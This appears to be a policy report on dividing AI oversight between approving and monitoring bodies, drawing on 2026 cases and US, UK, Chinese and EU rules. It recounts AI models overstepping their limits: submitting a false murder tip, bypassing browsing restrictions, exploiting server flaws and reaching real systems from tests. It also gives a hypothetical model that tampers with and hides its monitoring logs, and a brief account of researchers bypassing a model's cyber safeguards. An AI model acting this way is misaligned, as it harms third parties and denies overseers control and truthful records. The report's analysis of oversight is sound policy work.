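A week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

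Researchers at Amazon then found a way around them. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

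| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The president signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The department lets some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

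The government acted three days after the release, while the FDA took nine months to settle the dispute over Bextra's boxed warning. Government testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch but had never formally approved it, so officials had no decision to retract. The government's quick response is therefore not evidence against the argument that approvers are slow to admit mistakes.

It is harder to say whether they were right to act. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could produce the same exploit code. If so, the bypass added little to what attackers could already do. But the Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous for general release without safeguards. If the safeguards are easy to bypass, the public version carries some of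 the same danger. Even a harmless bypass is a reason to look for worse ones, though it does not prove they exist.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the Commerce Department gave no details of its concern in its first letter, and Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence by the time it shut the models down. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI's results are not public.

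In response to the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that over 100 cybersecurity researchers had objected to the suspension because it hampered their defensive work. Both the extra blocking and the disruption to defensive work may have resulted from a false alarm.

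The episode also showed that the body that tests a model need not be the one that decides. Amazon gave the warning, and according to Baran, NSA reviewers also raised concerns. CAISI tested the safeguards, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, made the decision. The June order gives the bureau no role. Four weeks after the president signed an order disclaiming any power of approval, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

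Under the conditions in Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic agreed to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases them. *Fable is Back*, Alberto's commentary on the letter, points out that this last commitment also covers "future models". The department kept the right to demand a licence again if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. The federal government therefore has something close to a combined body with powers over Anthropic, since it can influence the next release and expects warnings about the current one. This arrangement rests on a letter that does not bind other developers.

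Export controls are also an awkward tool for this purpose because they restrict the use of a technology by people abroad and by foreigners in the United States. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Export controls would be even less useful to the department if a model were giving American patients dangerous medical advice.

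### A licence in all but name

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process that month. It had planned an open release of its GPT-5.6 model, but on 26 June it launched only a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with the government. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* says the White House requested the pause in consultation with its science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

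In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. He calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to an official restricting a model in secret, with no published standard and no obvious way to appeal. A president could use that power to favour one company over another.

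Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. As of October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Secrecy is partly justified, because publishing a test of cyberattack skills could help attackers or let developers train models for the test. The government's need to hide who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it is less clear.

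The legal basis is weak too. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing through the order, because the order invoked no statute authorizing it. Commerce relied on export law instead. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether that law fits. One difficulty is that the law treats access to a technology as an export, but the outputs that worried officials did not exist until someone prompted the model. Another is that in May 2025 the same administration rescinded a rule creating an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer might therefore win in court, but it would be fighting an agency whose goodwill it needed for its next release.

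Critics disagree about the remedy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials practiced the worst kind of licensing by acting after release without any formal testing process or agreed threshold. Anthropic wants Congress to let the government block unsafe models through a transparent process. The James Madison Institute wants to keep the tests voluntary and leave them with CAISI, because it expects any later administration to use a regulatory "choke point" as a political weapon.

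Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A time limit would reduce the harm from mistakes. In the earlier example, the public lost 25 units of benefit when a sound product was wrongly withdrawn. If those 25 units are a full year's benefit, wrongly suspending the product for 19 days, as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, would lose only about 1.3 units. The government can also use those days to gather better evidence.

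### What California and New York require after release

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs reach. Such a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The law recognises four kinds:

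- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

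A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in particular ways, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or helping with a biological weapon.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have set a standard for deployment, but no official would have checked in advance whether a model met it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended law drops the ban and largely follows California's.

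| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| Who can seek fines | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

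If an incident in California poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, although few outsiders could recognise most of the incidents on the list.

California also requires developers to disclose some information from before deployment. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and explain how far outside evaluators took part. These larger developers must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. None of these documents needs state approval.

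California's Office of Emergency Services can review an incident report and pass it on, and from 2027 it must publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. It cannot order a developer to change or withdraw a model. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to report, for misleading the public or for breaking its own published safety rules, but the penalty under SB 53 is a fine. The FDA's monitoring office could at least try to persuade the agency's approving office, whereas California has no approving office for the Office of Emergency Services to advise.

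### Whether warnings cross between Washington and the states

Suppose that CAISI tests a model before release and finds that it sometimes switches off the logs its developer uses to monitor it. The developer retrains the model, the behaviour no longer appears in tests, and the model goes on sale. Four months later, while working for the developer's own staff, the model tampers with its logs again and hides the tampering. The developer decides that this meets California's definition of a reportable incident and reports it within 15 days.

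The Office of Emergency Services would see a single strange incident. If CAISI's testers learned of it, they would recognize that the fix had failed, which is much more alarming because it casts doubt on every other model the developer repaired in the same way. SB 53 allows the state to send incident reports to the federal government but does not require it to, and officials must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The developer might or might not tell CAISI itself under their voluntary agreement.

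California has even less access to federal test results. A state law cannot require a federal agency to hand them over. The NSA's benchmark is classified, the June order provides confidentiality for developers, and CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing. California's officials would have to rely on the developer's public report, which might mention that a federal agency had tested the model but not that there had once been a problem with the logs.

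The two systems also cover different problems. The Amazon bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal probably did not count as a critical safety incident in California, since it caused no injury or catastrophe and the model had not deceived its developer. A state monitor could therefore have followed the law and never heard of it. If a developer lost control of a model and someone died, the developer could meet its duties under SB 53 without telling the federal testers anything.

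A federal reporting law could close this gap. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, argues that voluntary reporting has proved insufficient, and wants mandatory reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents. California's SB 53 already allows the state to recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. Developers could then meet the state's reporting requirement by following the federal rule. The federal rule need not require that California receive copies of the reports, so by recognising it the state could give up its own access to incident reports and leave the federal government to receive them.

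The federal government has so far put more effort into overriding state AI laws than into coordinating with them. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, considers it uncertain whether the funding threat is legal, because that depends on each programme's rules. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy explaining when a state might be forcing developers to alter "truthful outputs". The firm notes that this policy would not override state law.

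Only Congress could do that cleanly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Center for AI Safety says the bill would keep state laws on AI deployment and require independent audits of frontier developers. SB 53 doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it regulates developers but many of the incidents it covers would happen after deployment. If the bill passed, a court might have to decide whether it suspended SB 53's reporting duty.

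*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators on a Senate draft wanted to go further, with a legal duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. Such a law would give the United States a formal approver. If it also removed the state reporting rules without replacing them, the country would lose the only monitors to which developers are legally required to report these incidents.

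### Britain tests without regulating, and China does both

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It tests frontier models, often before release, and publishes research on their risks. Developers give it access voluntarily. It is not a regulator and cannot delay a release or withdraw a model. Other bodies regulate the use of AI in their own fields. The medicines regulator covers medical devices, for example, and the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data. These regulators can act against a particular product or company, but no AI law requires the institute to send them its findings or requires them to send reports of harm to the institute.

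The institute has an advantage as a source of warnings because it has no approvals of its own to defend and can report a weakness without judging whether the model should stay on sale. But it depends on continued access to models. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but three days after the launch British users lost the model because of a decision in Washington. If the unpublished American framework does prevent developers from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments, the institute could lose much of its early access to the most capable ones.

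China comes closest to having one body oversee AI both before and after deployment. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to assess the service's security and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, they must do this before a public launch. A 2024 technical standard calls for testing the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content, so a high score does not show that a model is safe in other respects.

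The same authority supervises the service afterwards. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter. Officials can inspect the provider, demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms, and order it to suspend the service. Other ministries share some of this work. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

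A Chinese official who receives a report can therefore look up what the company filed before launch and act without anyone else's agreement. But the Cyberspace Administration has an incentive to defend its own approvals, and Chinese journalists and researchers have little freedom to embarrass it because it also controls what appears online. No public study seems to have measured how quickly it detects failures, so it is unclear whether this apparently simpler arrangement works better.

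### Registration as a shared foundation

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a registry of AI models, which would help under any of these arrangements. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, observes that the United States registers cars, pesticides and securities offerings but not AI models. She, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed such a registry in 2023. A developer would have to register its most advanced models before deploying them in the country. It would disclose only to the government how much computing power and data it had used, where the data came from, which tests it had run, and what it knew about the models' abilities and risks.

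The developer would not have to pass any test. Hadfield argues that governments cannot yet specify good tests because companies hold most of the knowledge they would need, and that registration would let officials gain that knowledge first. Officials could compare disclosures from every developer. If one reported a dangerous ability that its competitors had not tested for, officials could ask them to test for it.

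The registry would help split oversight because the approver and the monitor would start from the same file. In the example of the tampered logs, an incident report would carry the model's registration number, and staff in California could use it to find out what the developer had known before release. This would work only if the law gave state bodies access to the registry, which Hadfield does not discuss. The registry would also need a new entry for each significant update, or the number would soon refer to a model that no longer existed. New York will take a small step in this direction in 2027, when it begins registering large developers, though not their models. Each developer must file a statement with the state's new office identifying itself and its main owners.

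Officials could also use registration to withdraw a model from use. Hadfield would require commercial customers to check that a model was registered, possibly each time their software called it, much as employers must check that a new employee may legally work. If officials suspended the registration, customers would have to stop using the model. Unlike the export controls of June 2026, this "off-switch" would apply to both domestic and foreign users. It would be less effective for models whose weights anyone can download, because a business could run its own copy without contacting the developer. Hadfield leaves open whether such a business should have to check the model's registration.

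An off-switch would let officials use the registry to control models as well as record them. If they could suspend any model without a published standard, they would have the power that Conner objects to, with a firmer legal basis. The registry would also have a familiar weakness, since it would contain only what developers chose to disclose. Penalties for incomplete answers would help, but officials would need independent evidence to know that an answer was incomplete.

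The table compares the arrangements for general-purpose models in December 2026.

| Place | Approver | Monitor | Power to withdraw | Legal channel between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | None in law; the White House and Commerce Department in practice | CAISI, by voluntary agreement | Commerce Department, through export controls that may not fit | No general one; Anthropic has made its own commitments |
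| California | None | Office of Emergency Services | None under SB 53 | The state may send reports to the federal government |
| New York, from January 2027 | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None under the RAISE Act | No duty on federal testers to share results |
| United Kingdom | None | Existing regulators, each in its own field | The same regulators, for particular products or uses | No AI law links them to the AI Security Institute |
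| China | Cyberspace Administration, for services offered to the public | The same authority, with other ministries | The same authority | Mostly internal |
| European Union, most capable models | None | AI Office | European Commission | Internal |

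## Do reports of AI failures reach a body that can act on them?

An oversight body can't act on AI failures it never hears about, whether it oversees AI alone or shares the job with another body. For medicines, researchers have estimated how many harms go unreported by comparing official reports with independent counts. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI. The nearest substitute is the AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can add to and that draws heavily on news coverage. It accepts reports of any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system.

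### What a public database can show

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, searched this database for signs that three sets of oversight rules work when AI systems fail: the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency, for managing AI risk. They started with 1,365 records, kept only incidents from 2020 to 2026, and removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance, which left 480.

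Software scored each incident against nine provisions by searching reports about it for keywords and combining the results with the database's own entries, such as how the failure came to light. In 77.1% of the incidents, it found no sign of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act describes. Of the incidents that seemed serious enough for a formal report under Article 73, 82.9% showed no sign of one. The GDPR applied to 219 incidents, and for 92.2% of these there was too little evidence to judge. The software found a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of all incidents, though companies usually acted only after the harm and under outside pressure.

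Companies' own monitoring found 24 of the 480 failures, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues draw their main conclusion from comparing these two groups.

| How the failure came to light | Incidents | Compliant or partly compliant with Article 72 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own monitoring | 24 | 21 | 87.5% |
| Outsiders | 456 | 24 | 5.3% |

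The researchers take the gap as a sign that internal monitoring leads to much better compliance, but the compliance score depends partly on how the failure came to light. For example, a crude rule would count an incident as partly compliant if the database credits internal monitoring with the discovery or if the word "monitoring" appears in the reports. If the word appeared in 5% of reports in both groups, incidents credited to internal monitoring would score 100% and the others 5%, even if the companies behaved identically in every other way. The actual rule must have been less crude, since three of the 24 incidents credited to internal monitoring failed it, but some of the gap still comes from how the score is defined.

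Mumtaz and colleagues also ran a statistical test, which showed that a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a scoring rule that favours one group would also produce a gap that isn't due to chance. On the NIST framework, whose score depends less on monitoring, the gap is much smaller, at 95.8% against 58.1%.

The paper warns that 24 incidents is a small sample, and that companies with good monitoring may simply be better run. It still uses those incidents as a stand-in for what better monitoring could achieve, and suggests that compliance with the AI Act could rise from under 10% to over 85%. It says this is not a causal estimate, but the figure seems useful only if it is one.

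The figure of 77.1% is a better measure of news coverage than of what companies did. A journalist writing about a faulty algorithm has little reason to describe the company's monitoring plan, and may not know whether the company filed a confidential report with a regulator. Article 72 did not apply until August 2026, so probably none of these companies was breaking it. It also covers only high-risk systems on the EU market, but Mumtaz and colleagues applied it to all 480 incidents.

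The 5% figure may greatly underestimate the share of failures that companies find. Faults that a company discovers and quietly fixes will rarely appear in a public database. If every failure found by outsiders became public but only 1 in 50 of those found by companies did, the 24 incidents that companies found would represent 1,200, and companies would have found 72% of all failures. Automated monitors caught most of the incidents in the cloud-services study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, although many of those were probably technical faults that harmed nobody.

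The database shows that outsiders usually expose the AI failures that become public. But Mumtaz and colleagues count regulators together with journalists and users, so we can't tell how often a body with the power to act heard about a failure. To see where a report goes and how long it takes, we have to follow a single case.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form and indicated that it might know something about one of the murders.

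Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the records of their unsolved murder website, labelled as spam and never forwarded to them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's call to 7 October. Citing TechCrunch, Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic found out more than two months after the tip was submitted.

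| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the false tip | 0 |
| After 18 September | Anthropic discovers it | More than 62 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic and the police make it public | 83 |

If the press report is right, more than three quarters of the delay had passed before Anthropic knew anything had gone wrong. The company then took at most 19 days to tell the police.

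Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes how Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says that it notified each agency, briefed the White House and found minimal real-world impact. It left the organisations unnamed, partly at their request, which makes it hard for outsiders to work out how long the other cases took.

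The disclosure led to action. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that the White House responded by directing AI firms to secure their systems. But Anthropic chose whom to tell, and no law seems to have named a body that should have received the report. The police could discard the tip but had no authority over the model.

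The case also doesn't fit neatly into either pre-deployment or post-deployment oversight. Haiku 4.5 had been on the market since 2025, so any testing before its release was long over. But on 18 July Anthropic, not a customer, was using the model, so a monitor that watched only customers' use would have missed the tip.

### Records that nobody had read

Other failures in 2026 also came to light indirectly. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in in July prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, according to Fortune (2026). Among 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet from inside a test.

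Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some runs, which staff noticed in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. In all four incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to someone else's real system. It had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it internet access.

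Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no further cases as serious as the four. It published this result on 9 September, before it reportedly discovered the false tip in Philadelphia. Either the search did not cover that test, or the tip did not look serious enough to stand out.

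A developer can therefore hold a complete record of a failure for months without knowing that the failure happened. This weakens one of AI's apparent advantages over medicine. A doctor who sees an adverse reaction at least knows that the patient is ill, but a developer can't learn of a failure from a transcript until a person or a program checks it for the right kind of problem.

These cases are also hard to classify as either internal or external detection, a distinction that Mumtaz and colleagues draw. Anthropic's staff found all four break-ins, but they started looking because a competitor had made a disclosure, and they found the last one because an outside evaluator was about to receive the files. An oversight body might achieve a good deal just by regularly asking for records.

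One public body did find a failure by itself. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the internet deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had run the tests and held the logs, so it didn't need a report from the developer. It published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic's assessment followed on 23 October. The institute was also partly responsible for the accident, and has since stopped leaving the internet on by default. An oversight body that tests powerful models can cause harm itself, which gives it the same motive as a company to keep quiet, although the institute did disclose this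 incident.

### Which failures the rules cover

Most reporting systems would exclude the Philadelphia case simply because nobody was hurt. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main definitions of an AI incident and find that the definitions differ most in how they treat harm that could have happened but did not. The table applies these definitions to the false tip.

| Definition | Covers near misses? | Who receives reports | Would the false tip count? |
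|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | The database's editors | Probably |
| OECD | No | Nobody in particular | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | No | A national authority or the AI Office | Probably not |
| California and New York | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | A state office | No |

In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common framework of 29 criteria for reporting AI incidents, intended as a benchmark for every country and industry. It covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of labour and intellectual property law, and harm to property, communities or the environment, a broader range than the EU's list of serious incidents. But the framework only describes what a good report contains, and does not oblige companies to write reports or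 governments to read them.

Aviation and other dangerous industries systematically collect reports of near misses, because the same fault may cause a disaster next time. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely used equivalent for AI. The false tip shows why one would be useful. Only a spam label stopped it, and a more convincing tip might have led detectives to investigate an innocent person. But a rule requiring reports of every near miss could overwhelm a small office, particularly if a developer's software flagged millions of transcripts.

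Reporting systems that cover the same failure collect different information about it. The European Commission's form starts with open questions, such as what went wrong, and concentrates on identifying the product, for example by its serial number and software version. The OECD asks how much autonomy the system had, whether several systems interacted, and whether the AI was the direct cause or one factor among several. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, proposes asking for the technical documents that describe the model. The Commission's questions about who was affected focus on users. The Philadelphia police were not users of Claude, so their experience would fit the OECD's form better.

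The forms give no rule for counting incidents. The nine runs that went wrong in the British tests could count as one incident or nine, and a regulator comparing two developers would need to know which method each had used. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with how to count a single faulty model that causes harm in many products.

Tighter deadlines would not have made much difference in the Philadelphia case, because the deadline starts only when a company learns of an incident, so it never starts if the company never searches its records. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force and had covered the false tip, Anthropic could have met it and still reported the tip more than two months late.

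A report that reaches a government may go no further. *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) introduces a study by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. The study calls existing ways of sharing and responding to AI risks across borders "inadequate for effective governance" and proposes six pillars for a better system. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that no working criteria exist for deciding when a government should stop handling an incident alone and involve other countries. The British tests raise this question because a public institute was running an American company's model on the open internet. The two studies share an author, so they don't independently confirm each other, but if such criteria existed, someone in the field would probably have noticed.

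In an earlier report on preparing for serious AI incidents, The Future Society (2026) concludes that the capacity to respond exists only on paper and that enforcement is largely absent. It also says that it is difficult to give companies good reasons to disclose. The disclosure problem comes first, because governments cannot share reports they never received.

### What mandatory reporting has produced so far

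California's first annual summary for general-purpose AI is not due until 2027, and the EU does not appear to have published a count. Until official figures are available, the public depends on what companies choose to publish. In September, for example, OpenAI disclosed six reports of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models, according to Fortune.

The longest record of compulsory reporting about automated systems comes from cars, and it suggests how figures on AI failures may mislead. In June 2022 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, published its first summary, which covered about ten months. Manufacturers had reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and 273 of them involved Teslas. NHTSA warned against using the figures to rank manufacturers. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they send data back automatically, so the company learned of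 crashes that another manufacturer might never have heard about.

Likewise, an AI developer that searches 481 million transcripts will have more to report than one that searches none, so its record will look worse. For the first few years, regulators should probably worry more about a developer that reports no incidents than one that reports several. They could allow for these differences if they knew how many transcripts each developer had searched and how often people had used its system.

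Developers' public policies suggest that they differ in how they look for failures. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers. Six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, and about half described a dedicated process for investigating incidents. Only Microsoft and Nvidia clearly explained how somebody could trace an AI output to its source, though companies may do more than they publish. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days, but without this kind of tracing they had no way of knowing that an AI model had written it.

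### Which gap comes first

Warnings about AI can get lost between a developer and the government, or between one public body and another. On the evidence so far, the first obstacle is getting warnings from the developer to any public body. In the Philadelphia case and the January break-in, officials had no warning to act on or pass along because the developer had not yet found the failure in its own records.

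A rough calculation shows why increasing reports should come before improving cooperation between public bodies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that public bodies hear about 10 of every 100 serious AI failures and that 7 of those 10 reports reach an office with the power to act. Perfect cooperation would raise the total from 7 to 10. Doubling the number of failures that developers find and report would raise it to 14, even if cooperation did not improve. Better cooperation becomes more valuable as more reports come in. Drug regulators receive enough reports that a stalled label change like Arava's could matter a great deal, but AI regulators do not yet receive that many.

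This conclusion calls for caution. Anyone can see the delay when a developer discovers an old failure and publishes it, but outsiders may not learn that a warning has stalled between two government offices until there is an audit or a disaster, as happened at the FDA and the FAA. AI oversight is too new to have had many audits, so some warnings may already have stalled between, say, CAISI and the Commerce Department without the public knowing.

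The evidence also comes mostly from one company that chose to publish its failures. Other developers may find problems faster or hide them better, but in either case a public body would learn of them late or not at all unless it had its own source of evidence, as the British institute did. Creating a separate monitor would not by itself provide that evidence. If the monitor relied on developers' reports, it would have learned about the false tip no sooner than the Philadelphia police did.

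## How can two bodies be linked so that warnings are not lost?

A report of harm that reaches an oversight body still has to get to someone who understands it and can act on it. Lawmakers who separate approval from monitoring can link the two bodies in several ways, most of which other industries have tried. Many of these links would also help a single body that does both jobs, since warnings have stalled between offices inside the FDA and the FAA.

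### Passing on what the approver knows

The easiest link to set up is a written handover. When the approver clears a system, it gives the monitor a file of the known risks, the tests that nobody ran and the open questions. At the FAA, writing such a file would probably have revealed that several engineers who certified the 737 MAX had never had a full picture of MCAS. Writing the file takes staff time, and the approver may be tempted to leave out serious open questions because they make the approval look shaky, or to list hundreds of trivial ones, which protects it from blame but hides the few that matter. A limit of, say, ten entries would help with the second problem.

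Recording a question in the file does not ensure that anyone answers it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which came with 85 commitments to do further studies. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 and submitted another 8 for review, leaving 60% unfinished. Some long studies may have been on schedule, but the people monitoring the drugs still lacked the results. Each question in the file therefore needs a measure, a threshold and someone who is required to act.

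Suppose an approver clears Larch, an invented general-purpose model that answers customers' questions and carries out tasks on companies' computers. The handover file lists three untested risks.

| Untested risk | Why nobody tested it | Measure | Threshold | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch uses passwords that nobody gave it during tasks lasting days | The longest test lasted four hours | The developer scans the logs of all longer tasks, and staff check every hit | Two confirmed cases in a month | The monitor decides within 5 days whether to cap tasks at four hours |
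| Its medical advice is more dangerous in other languages | Doctors checked only English replies | Doctors read 2,000 medical replies a month in each of ten other languages | 10 dangerous replies in one language in a month | The approver restricts medical advice in that language within 14 days or publishes its reasons for refusing |
| Customers weaken its safeguards by training it further | No customised versions existed yet | The developer repeats 500 safety tests on 100 random customised versions a month | One version fails more than 10 tests | The developer suspends that version within 2 days |

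The threshold for medical advice is 10 dangerous replies among the 2,000 that doctors check each month in each language. In the English tests, 0.2% of Larch's medical replies were dangerous. At that rate, doctors would find about 4 dangerous replies in a monthly check of another language, and would find 10 or more by chance in about 0.8% of checks. Ten languages make 120 checks a year, so the monitor should expect about one false alarm a year. If the true rate in some language is 1%, the doctors will almost certainly reach the threshold in the first month. If it is 0.5%, they have a 54% chance of reaching it in any one month and about a 90% chance within three.

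Lowering the threshold to 8 would raise that 54% to 78% but also produce about six false alarms a year. The two bodies have to settle this trade-off before anyone reports harm. Settling it early makes it harder for the approver to ask for one more comparison, which the FDA's approving office did with Bextra.

In the second month, doctors find 13 dangerous replies in Portuguese, and the monitor tells the approver the same day. To make the deadline effective, the law could impose the restriction automatically on day 15 if the approver has neither restricted the advice nor explained why not. The approver could still disagree with a warning, but would have to give its reasons to prevent the restriction.

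A file cannot record every doubt raised in a meeting, which is one reason the Institute of Medicine wanted monitoring staff on approval teams. But a monitoring body with 30 staff that lends one to each of ten teams gives up a third of its staff, and those ten may later hesitate to criticise an approval they helped prepare. To reduce this risk, they could comment in writing without voting, and a colleague who was not on the team could assess the first reports of harm.

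The two bodies can also share a database of incidents, which the Californian agencies overseeing Cruise did not have. A database needs legal backing, because agencies often cannot pass on a company's secrets without explicit permission. The AI Now Institute suggests that a new AI agency might need the power to exchange confidential information with other enforcement agencies. Each additional organisation with access to sensitive material gives thieves another target. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information.

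### Risks that no file can list

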